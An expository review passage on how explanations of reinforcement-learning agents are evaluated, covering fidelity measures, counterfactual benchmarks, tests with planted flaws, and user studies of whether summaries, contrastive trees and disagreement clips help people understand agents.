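Replaying recorded actions tests a simulator only on what the agent did, because there is no recording of the alternatives. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* uses an ordinary driving simulator in place of reality to test models that predict video. The benchmark runs the same simulated world three times. In the first run, the car drives as it originally did and an event occurs, such as one involving a car waiting in a side street. In the second, the car drives differently and everything else replays exactly, which provides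 the correct answer for the model's prediction. In the third, the car drives the new way but the event is absent, so a prediction that resembles this run has probably left out the event. The method measures how far the model departs from the simulator, so it does not detect the simulator's own errors. Even a perfect simulator may not show what would have happened on one past occasion, since several causal models can fit the same data.

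Five clips are very little evidence of how often something happens. An agent that fails in 45% of episodes has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five of five random episodes ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, a user would need about 300 random episodes without a failure. Both calculations assume random sampling, so they don't work for clips that an algorithm has selected.

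The horizon often matters a lot, and its effect is easy to check. In the corridor with the goal five steps away, last-state importance dropped from its highest value to zero when the horizon grew from six steps to seven. A pair of trajectories that ranks highly at only one of these horizons is a poor choice for a summary.

Checking Q-values takes more work, because returns vary. In the gridworld with the ice, returns for going right have a standard deviation of 4.4, so it would take about 150 rollouts to bring two standard errors down to 0.71, the gap between the two routes. Clifford F and colleagues did a less demanding check of this kind and found that alternatives could beat the trajectories chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS gap.

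A forced action can also mislead by taking the policy into unfamiliar states. Suppose COViz forces a car onto the hard shoulder, where it has never driven, and it crashes a few seconds later. The clip accurately shows what this policy would do there, but the hard shoulder may be safe for a policy trained on it. If a second policy, trained from those states, drives on without trouble, then the first crashed because it lacked training there, and the clip doesn't explain why the hard shoulder was a bad choice.

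### Three meanings of "fidelity"

Papers often report a number called fidelity, which can measure different things. In RACCER, it depends on how likely the policy is to follow the path to a counterfactual state.

More often, fidelity is the agreement in actions between a policy $\pi$ and a simplified copy $\hat\pi$, such as a decision tree. *ReShap* (2026) uses the formula

$$F_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\right]$$

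which is the share of the states in a set $S$ where the two choose the same action.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to a graph that summarises how an agent steers around obstacles. Each point on the graph represents a group of similar states and shows their average estimated reward and risk. Arrows show the actions that lead from one group to another. The graph predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions in normal conditions. This fell to 42.8% when an attacker forced harmful actions on the agent, and to between 32% and 34% for three agents with added safety mechanisms. The graph's risk estimates had normalised errors of 33% to 63%, although the paper's introduction puts them below 33.5%.

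In the same paper's user study, people who saw these graphs answered 77.4% of questions correctly about agents with safety mechanisms and 60.4% about attacked agents without them. People therefore did better where the graphs predicted fewer of the agents' actions. One question was whether the agent would reach its goal safely, which is easier to guess for a protected agent. The result illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by users' success.

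An imitation that matches a policy's actions more often doesn't necessarily perform more like the policy. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) compared sets of rules that imitate an agent in a mobile-network task. The set that matched most often chose the agent's action about 80% of the time, but a set that matched only about 70% of the time lost the least performance when it replaced the agent.

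Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed measuring the difference in performance between a model and the transparent model offered as its explanation. If the first detects 99.5% of cancers and the second detects 95.5%, the difference is 4 percentage points. Rosenfeld argued that a user's satisfaction means little when the two follow different logic. Rosenfeld also wrote that a difference of zero makes the models equivalent, but two models that each miss one cancer in 200 could miss different patients.

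Fidelity can also mean the loss of performance when somebody interferes with the parts that an explanation calls important. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the common approach. For a method that ranks states, one can write it as

$$F_{\text{perturb}}(K) = \eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_{-K})$$

where $\eta$ is the expected total reward and $\pi_{-K}$ is the policy with random actions in the $K$ states ranked most important. A large drop counts in the explanation's favour. The reverse test puts random actions in the $K$ states ranked least important, where the drop should be small.

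This test would suit HIGHLIGHTS, which is meant to identify the states that matter, but not to show why the policy acts as it does in them. Attackers use the same idea. According to Cheng and colleagues, interfering with only 10% of an agent's steps can greatly reduce its reward, and attacks do more damage when they follow explanations with higher fidelity.

The result of a faithfulness test can depend heavily on how the test changes the features. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods that rank the features of a state in *XRL-Bench*. On Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, their own method, TabularSHAP, came first when they replaced the important features with zeros and measured how often the agent kept its action. It came sixth when they added a little noise to those features and measured how much the agent's output changed. Zero is also not a neutral value in this task,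 since it describes a cart in the middle of the track with its pole upright.

Agreement in actions does not help to judge clips of real rollouts. The policy chose every action in them except the forced ones, so even unrepresentative clips would score perfectly.

### A copy that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a decision tree copies a driving policy, and the two agree in 980 of 1,000 states. In the other 20, the policy fails to brake and the car crashes a moment later, whereas the tree brakes. Someone who studied the tree would conclude that the agent avoids these crashes.

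The agreement formula treats all the states alike. A more general version gives each state a weight $w(s)$:

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\mathbb{1}\left[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\right]}{\sum_s w(s)}$$

Suppose an episode lasts about 100 steps and the agent enters one of the 20 dangerous states once every ten episodes, so these states make up 0.1% of its steps. The difference in return between the best and worst action is 100 in them and 0.1 in the others.

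| Weight of each state | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Equal | 98% |
| How often the agent visits it | 99.9% |
| Visits multiplied by the difference in return | 50% |

Weighting by visits makes the tree look better because the agent is rarely in danger. If the agent spent 30% of its time in the 20 states, agreement would drop to 70% and the same weighting would make the tree look worse. Weighting by consequences as well makes the mismatches count for about as much as all the agreements together ($0.001 \times 100$ against $0.999 \times 0.1$).

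The 50% is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the size of the penalties. Reporting that the tree is wrong about one episode in ten would be clearer. The tree would pass a test that checked only for lost performance, since it drives better than the policy it is supposed to explain.

The comparison should also cover states that the copy reaches when it chooses the actions itself. After one choice that differs from the policy's, the copy may enter states that the policy never visits and where nobody has compared the two.

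### Changing the game to test a claim

The most direct way to test an account of an agent's reasons is to change the supposed reason and see what the agent does. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this for saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first reviewed 11 papers that used the maps and found 46 claims about what agents were attending to, 40 of which were also used to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

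Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims in versions of two Atari games that let them reposition objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, so people say that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the highlight depended on the tunnel itself, it should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, the highlight's strength changed with the tunnel's position, even when the researchers shifted the ball and paddle sideways too.

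That result undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims. The agent may still aim, because the researchers measured how the map changed, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, the researchers also measured behaviour. The maps strongly highlighted the displayed score, possibly because the agent used it to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, so it did depend on the score in some way. But the map hardly changed, and was almost no help in predicting how much each alteration would reduce the reward.

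The last claim was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one enemy tended to be more salient when it was near the player and another when it was far away, and both correlations were statistically significant. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, both correlations disappeared.

An experimenter who changes one feature of a game state has to check whether other features change too. Moving the player, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues preferred changes that preserve the concept being tested, such as reflecting the board.

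The same approach could test what people conclude from clips. Suppose a COViz video shows a car moving right as it approaches a lorry, and a viewer concludes that it moved to avoid the lorry. The experimenter removes the lorry and reruns the policy. If the car still moves right, the viewer was wrong, though the video was accurate. A disagreement clip might suggest that one driver overtakes because it accepts smaller gaps in traffic. The experimenter could vary the gap from 10 to 50 metres and record the gap at which each driver starts to overtake. If both start at the same gap, their disagreement must have another cause.

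### Rebuilding the policy from its summary

A summary should also let someone work out what the agent does in states it leaves out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treated this as an optimisation problem. They looked for the summary $T$, made of $k$ states and the agent's actions in them, that solves

$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

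where $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that a learner $M$ rebuilds from the summary, and $\rho$ measures its similarity to the real policy $\pi$.

The answer depends on how the learner generalises. An imitation learner assumes that the agent acts similarly in similar states. An inverse reinforcement learner infers the rewards the agent is pursuing and then works out how to pursue them. Lage and colleagues made summaries for each kind of learner and also tested them on the other kind.

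One test used a board of 81 coloured squares, where each colour had its own reward. Each learner received a summary of the policy's actions in 24 states chosen to suit that learner. The imitation learner then correctly predicted 63% of the remaining actions, and the inverse reinforcement learner 91%. When the learners swapped summaries, they scored only 20% and 24%, about as well as guessing, even though every action in both summaries was genuine. The mismatch mattered less in some other cases, such as Pac-Man, where the inverse reinforcement learner did about as well with either summary.

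Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict nine actions from a summary. In a simulation of HIV treatment, 78% of participants described looking for similar patients, as an imitation learner would. They were right 45% of the time with the summary made for imitation and 33% with the other summary; guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the coloured board, the kind of summary made no significant difference (38% and 37%), but people who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, against 27% for those who described copying similar squares.

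A rebuilding test therefore measures how much a particular learner can extract from a summary, as did the tests of learned reward functions that used a network in place of a person. A poor score may be due to the learner rather than the summary. For COViz, the training data would need to mark the action the system forced, or the learner would imitate the foil as well as the agent. For DISAGREEMENTS, the learner could rebuild both policies and predict their actions in new states. Those states should include many where the agents agree, since a learner trained only on disagreements may predict them everywhere.

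### Agents with planted flaws

Researchers can set a stricter test by building a flaw into an agent, so that they know what is wrong with it. The Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship is one example. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) applies a similar idea to behaviour trees, which are readable diagrams of conditions and actions that control a robot. Its "target recovery" score measures whether an explanation identifies a cause the researchers planted.

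For a driving policy, such a test could have four steps:

1. Train a normal driver and one that can't see cars on its left.
2. Confirm by experiment that the blindness affects the driving. The second driver may have learned to compensate, for example by never moving left.
3. Generate explanations for both drivers with the same settings.
4. Count how often the explanations reveal the flaw in the blind driver, and how often they seem to reveal it in the normal one.

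Counting false alarms matters because an explanation that makes every driver look blind would otherwise get full marks.

A collision in a COViz video would be evidence of the flaw only if the policy was in control. If the system forced the car to the left, even a driver with perfect sight would have hit the other car. The test could therefore show whether COViz's clips let viewers tell the policy's mistakes from the effects of the forced action.

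For DISAGREEMENTS, the test could measure whether the ranking helps users find disagreements caused by the blindness. Suppose these make up 2% of the disagreements between the two drivers. Five randomly chosen disagreements would include at least one of them about 10% of the time ($1 - 0.98^5$). If the algorithm's top five included one for 60 out of 100 pairs of drivers, the ranking would clearly be better than random selection.

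An explanation method that reveals planted flaws may still miss natural ones. Researchers can plant only the flaws they think of, and a driving policy that is completely blind on one side is easier to diagnose than one that slightly misjudges speeds in the rain.

### What the benchmarks measure

XRL-Bench scores only methods that rank features of the current state. The newer CRAFTER-XAI-Bench comes closer to testing claims about behaviour. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, trained three policies for Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft. One was rewarded for progress towards diamonds, another for carrying many items, and the third was penalised for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about these policies, such as when a policy would go to sleep.

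A language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions of what the policy would do if part of the state were different. The benchmark then makes those changes and runs the policy, and the score is the share of predictions that come true.

When a language model used the usual tools but did not check its explanations, they were highly plausible but mostly unfaithful, scoring 0.99 for fluency and 0.17 for faithfulness. Kim, Mun and colleagues then had the system split its draft into separate claims, test each one by altering the state and querying the policy, and remove or rewrite any that failed. This raised the faithfulness score to 0.46, while only asking the model to reflect on its draft gave 0.18.

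The system had an advantage because it checked its claims in much the same way as the benchmark scored them. Simpler claims also lead to easier questions. The researchers did not test whether people could make the predictions.

They also showed why the choice of task matters. On three standard tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 of the system that checked its claims. The model could do this because it could guess what a sensible classifier would do. A benchmark for policies therefore needs agents with unusual habits that are hard to guess.

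CRAFTER-XAI-Bench includes HIGHLIGHTS among the tools the system can consult, but it scores only the final text. Each prediction concerns one action immediately after a change, so the benchmark can't test claims about where an alternative would lead several steps later. It also has no task in which an explanation compares two policies.

Counterfactual explanations have better shared tests for ordinary predictive models than for reinforcement-learning policies. *CEL* (2026) compares 14 methods on 18 datasets, using measures such as validity and proximity. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to do the same for counterfactual trajectories or disagreement summaries. This may be partly because the methods produce such different outputs. Of the six works on counterfactual sequences that Saulières reviewed, some compare the rewards of the two sequences, some also compare how often certain actions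 occur, and one compares the types of risk.

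## Do these explanations help people understand agents?

Even a faithful explanation fails if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argued in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers rarely test for this properly. Most evaluate explanations without involving people, and those who recruit participants often ask only whether an explanation seemed clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers wanted researchers to use tasks with right and wrong answers to measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do.

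### What each task can show

Studies usually test understanding by asking people to predict the agent's next action. This task works for almost any agent with a small set of actions, and researchers can check the answer by querying the policy. But people can often guess the action from common sense, such as expecting a driving agent to brake at a red light without knowing anything about that particular agent. The next action also reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal.

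Predicting whether the agent will succeed is closer to what a developer needs to know before deployment. But if one outcome is much more common, as failure was in the four-room gridworld of Frost and colleagues, people can score well by always predicting that outcome.

Picking the better of two agents is a realistic task for someone choosing a product. A correct choice shows that the explanation conveyed a difference in quality, but a person may choose correctly after seeing one agent make a single obvious blunder, and still be unable to predict what either agent would do next.

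Asking people to rank an agent's preferences or identify its goal tests whether they can work out what the agent's training rewarded. Researchers know the answers because they train several agents on different reward functions. Gyevnar and Towers pointed out that training these agents takes extra work, and that the explanation can't state the goal without giving the answer away. They also suggested asking about sub-goals, such as crossing a bridge to reach a villager, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

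Deciding whether to delegate is the most practical task and the hardest to score. In the policy-update study, participants on average rated their trained agent as less skilled than themselves, because Solomon and colleagues had deliberately made its mistakes easy to spot. Someone who plays better than the agent should play the bonus round themselves, however well they understand the agent. The researchers did not report how well participants would have played, so a high rate of delegation isn't necessarily a good result.

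Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking people what change to the state would make the agent act differently. Counterfactual explanations often contain the answer to this question. If an explanation shows that the agent in the gridworld with the ice would go up with a red key, asking what would make it go up tests only memory, so a fair test has to use a new situation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes such a test for teams of agents. Participants saw a map on which a task had failed, with an explanation of the conditions that were not met, and then predicted what would happen on a second map.

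An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. GANterfactual-RL's frames helped people identify the objects that mattered to an agent but didn't help them choose between agents. People who used RACCER predicted actions well but did little better than guessing when they compared agents.

### Describing an agent by its differences

An explanation of a policy could be shorter if it covered only the differences from a policy the person already knows. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether such an explanation is also easier to use.

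Their participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Alice moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if an obstacle blocks that move. Participants then saw a decision tree for a different policy and predicted its action in a given square. A complete tree ended in an action on every branch. A contrastive tree gave

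$$e(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq \pi_{\text{Alice}}(s) \\ \text{"same as Alice"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose another player, Bob, always goes right in the last five columns and otherwise moves like Alice. The contrastive tree needs only two endings, "right" and "same as Alice". The complete tree needs five: right, up, down, and "stay put" for each of the two blocked moves.

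The policies in the experiment were randomly generated rules, not trained agents. Every tree matched its policy in at least 99% of the test states, so neither kind had an advantage in faithfulness. Small trees were three levels deep and had four or five leaves, and large ones were five levels deep and had nine or ten. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each kind of tree in each of four size conditions, with the tree still on the screen. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so most answers were correct, and the researchers used response time as their main measure.

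| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither (p = 0.052) | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither | Neither |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | Neither |

Guessing among the five actions would be right 20% of the time. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure, even when it was about half the size of the complete one.

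Narayanan and colleagues thought that keeping Alice's policy in mind might have taken extra effort. Participants did remember it, since 98% passed a memory check halfway through. But only half of the questions, those that led to a "same as Alice" ending, required people to recall what Alice would do. The paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.60) in a test of "contrast reference impact", which presumably compared the two kinds of question. If so, much of the difficulty may come from something else, perhaps having to read a tree with two kinds of ending.

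The researchers kept every tree small enough to fit on the screen. They suggested that contrastive trees might do better with much larger policies, because a huge complete tree would be very hard to understand. That is plausible, but for predicting a single action, the policies might need to be larger than one would expect before contrastive trees help. A reader follows just one branch, and a balanced tree with 1,000 endings is only about ten levels deep. Contrastive trees would save much more effort for someone who wanted to know how the agent behaves overall and would otherwise have to read the whole tree.

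The results may also not apply to everyone. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice. Each remaining participant used both kinds of tree, so the exclusions couldn't have given one kind better readers. But the 51 who remained were probably better than average at reading decision trees.

### Why disagreement clips helped

These results seem to conflict with the Frogger study in *I Don't Think So*, where showing people the differences between two agents helped a great deal, but the tasks were different. People choosing the better of two agents can ignore the states where both act alike. To predict one agent's next move, they also need to know what it does in those states, which a contrastive tree omits, so they have to rely on memory. Disagreement clips also show both agents, so people don't have to remember how the other one behaves.

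The results also depend on what each explanation is compared with. A complete tree already contains everything about the policy, so a contrastive tree can only present the same information more briefly. A HIGHLIGHTS summary shows five short clips from many hours of possible play, so replacing them with clips of disagreements gives people new information. Showing an old and a new policy on the board where their scores differ most also gives people new information.

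It may also matter that participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier and had no reason to expect another player to follow it, which made it a poor foil. An engineer who has worked with a policy for months expects its successor to behave similarly, and might find an explanation such as "the same as before, except at junctions" very easy to use.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four kinds of explanation on the same task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision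 and picked which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct | Average rating of their understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards expected in each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
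| Optimal Action Description | A description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

None of the four methods shows what would have followed another action, as COViz does, or how a second policy would behave, as DISAGREEMENTS does, so the results don't measure how well those two would work. They do suggest that watching an agent for several steps helps people infer its goal. No group simply watched the agent play on from the moment in question, though that might have worked as well as the training video.

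The results for individual goals show how people reached some of their answers. With the chart of expected rewards, people were right about half the time for the agent that tried to lose a life, and close to guessing for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so the sign alone was enough to identify it. With the description of the next action, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36% of all questions. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Even the video worked much better for the agent that ate pills and ghosts (69.3%) than for the one that ate dots (40.5%), because people often mistook the second agent for the first. Nobody got more than nine of the 16 questions right.

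People rated their understanding almost equally highly with the video and with the description of the next action, but they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the described actions, and only 28% of those 220 answers were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Confidence may therefore indicate accuracy only when an explanation gives people enough information to answer the question.

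Towers and colleagues listed several weaknesses of their study. Some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing. The survey had only four questions per explanation and no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. The agents also sometimes played badly, so their behaviour did not always suit their goals.

### When more explanation is too much

Combining COViz's videos with reward bars helped people rank an agent's preferences. But in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) found that combining explanations can also hinder people.

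The researchers brought 124 people, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course on AI, into a laboratory for two-hour sessions. Participants watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of up to four objects the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. After each decision, one group received no explanation, while the others saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

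Participants who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also helped a few people notice a flaw. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side while exploring at random, and its Q-values still included penalties for this after exploration had stopped. Eight participants described the agent's exaggerated expectation of these penalties. All eight had seen the reward bars, but they were only about one in eight of those who had.

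When people predicted the agent's actions, however, no explanation was best throughout, and no group clearly improved with practice. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with none were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to combine the agent's health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and predicted incorrectly.

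Explanations did help with some surprising decisions. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, even when one threatened a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city. Those who had seen reward bars were more likely to predict correctly, because the bars showed what the agent could gain from other targets. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden both this benefit and the harm at the other three.

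Anderson and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire to measure cognitive load, the mental effort of using the explanations. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of the two explanations would suggest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the group with both explanations had four rows of saliency maps to look at, while the saliency-only group had one.

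The amount of material may explain why combining explanations worked better with COViz. Its users saw one short video and six reward bars, three for each action, while Anderson and colleagues' participants could see 24 bars, each with five saliency maps. Both groups suggested letting users choose how much to see. That would also help with easy decisions. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so most users would have had little to gain from an explanation.

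### Comparing the studies

The table gives the main results of the studies most directly relevant to counterfactuals, policy comparison and the choice of task. Percentages in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and chance levels differ.

| Study | Task | People analysed | Baseline | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amitai and colleagues (COViz) | Rank preferences | 115 and 49 | COViz or reward bars alone | 33%, or 50% without the third answer | 64% and 63% with both; 40% to 48% with one |
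| Frost and colleagues | Pick the real continuation | 30 | Clips from the usual start | 33% | 36%, against 4% and 15% |
| Frost and colleagues | Predict success | 57 | Clips from the usual start | 50%, or about 75% by always answering "fail" | No significant difference |
| Huber and colleagues (GANterfactual-RL) | Name the objects that matter | 81 | No counterfactuals | About 0.3 of 3 points | 1.65 points, against 0.8 |
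| *I Don't Think So* (DISAGREEMENTS) | Pick the better player | 74 | HIGHLIGHTS | 50% | 24 to 49 percentage points better |
| Solomon and colleagues | Accept or reject an update | 280 | Demonstration on the same board | 50% | 73% correct about harmful updates, against 42% |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Predict the next action | 51 | Complete trees | 20% | Contrastive trees never significantly better |
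| Towers and colleagues | Identify the goal | 100 | Three other explanations | 25% | 53% for the best, 23% for the worst |
| Anderson and colleagues | Predict the next action and describe the agent | 124 | No explanation | 25% for most predictions | Better descriptions with both explanations; mixed predictions |

(The chance level for GANterfactual-RL assumes that people chose at random among the 21 ways to pick one or two of six objects. Two of the 21 earned the point for each agent.)

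Most of these studies compared one explanation with another. Gyevnar and Towers recommended that every study also include a group that gets no explanation, to measure what people would guess anyway. Anderson et al. and Huber et al. each included such a group, and COViz's first study had one that saw only summary clips. The control group in the policy-update study saw no demonstration, but its members couldn't reject updates, so they made no guesses. The nominal chance level of 50% is a poor substitute there, because 65% of the control group's updates improved the agent's average over all the boards. Someone who accepted all of those updates without looking would have been right that often.

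The participants were mostly crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Many explanations are meant to help developers find faults, and Gyevnar and Towers warned that an explanation that suits a researcher may not suit an ordinary user. Crowdworkers are suitable for testing what a passenger would learn from a clip. They may do worse than an engineer, who knows that a policy can fail in one room and succeed in the next. They may also do better, because researchers design the surveys for them and leave out most of the complications of a real system.

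Excluding participants can affect both the comparison between groups and which people the results apply to. Amitai and colleagues dropped 32 of the 147 people in their first study for failing an attention question or answering too fast. Such exclusions do little harm if the rules affect every group equally, but the rules affected groups unequally in GANterfactual-RL's study.

Small samples make null results hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. They ended up with 23 in the group that mattered most. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many people, or over 100 per group. Most of the studies had far fewer, so those that found no significant difference could have missed a modest but useful benefit.

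According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, researchers had by 2026 applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. The simulated highways in some studies are a little more realistic, but they still have only five actions and a few cars. Gyevnar and Towers accepted such environments as a first step and called for tests in settings closer to real use. Explanations could be more valuable in harder environments, where people can't work out the agent's behaviour unaided, but they could also become useless if five clips no longer cover enough of what the agent does.

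### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People often prefer explanations that help them less. In COViz's second study, 28 of the 49 participants gave the videos alone their top ranking, although they scored lowest with them. In its first study, participants who saw only summary clips had the highest average satisfaction but scored no better than guessing. The differences in satisfaction were not significant.

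In GANterfactual-RL's user study, people who saw no counterfactuals knew least about the agents, yet they were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older method's frames. Huber and colleagues reported only that GANterfactual-RL did not increase satisfaction compared with no counterfactuals. Their test for an increase gave p = 0.996, so a test for a decrease would have given about 0.004. GANterfactual-RL therefore probably made people less satisfied, even though they learned more from it.

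Stated trust can also be a misleading guide to performance. Pierson's master's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, compared video summaries of Ms. Pacman agents with explanations built from data about their play. The 232 participants predicted moves, identified risks and judged the agents' abilities. They gave more correct answers with the data-based explanations, but their stated trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with their performance.

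The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested explanations from an expert system that taught people about US Social Security. Some were "placebic", meaning they looked like explanations but had no useful content. Users were satisfied with these too, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores.

Satisfaction and performance sometimes rise together. The explanations for teams of agents in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* improved people's predictions and received higher ratings than the baseline, even though they were more complex. RACCER's user study had the same pattern.

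The mismatch elsewhere may arise because people judge an explanation partly by how easy it is to take in. A short clip of an agent doing well is easy to watch and raises no doubts. A second trajectory or a set of reward bars takes more effort, and may show that the agent is stranger than it looked. Ratings are still worth collecting, since people may not use a tool they find unpleasant. But a researcher who chose explanations by satisfaction alone would have rejected some of those that taught people the most.
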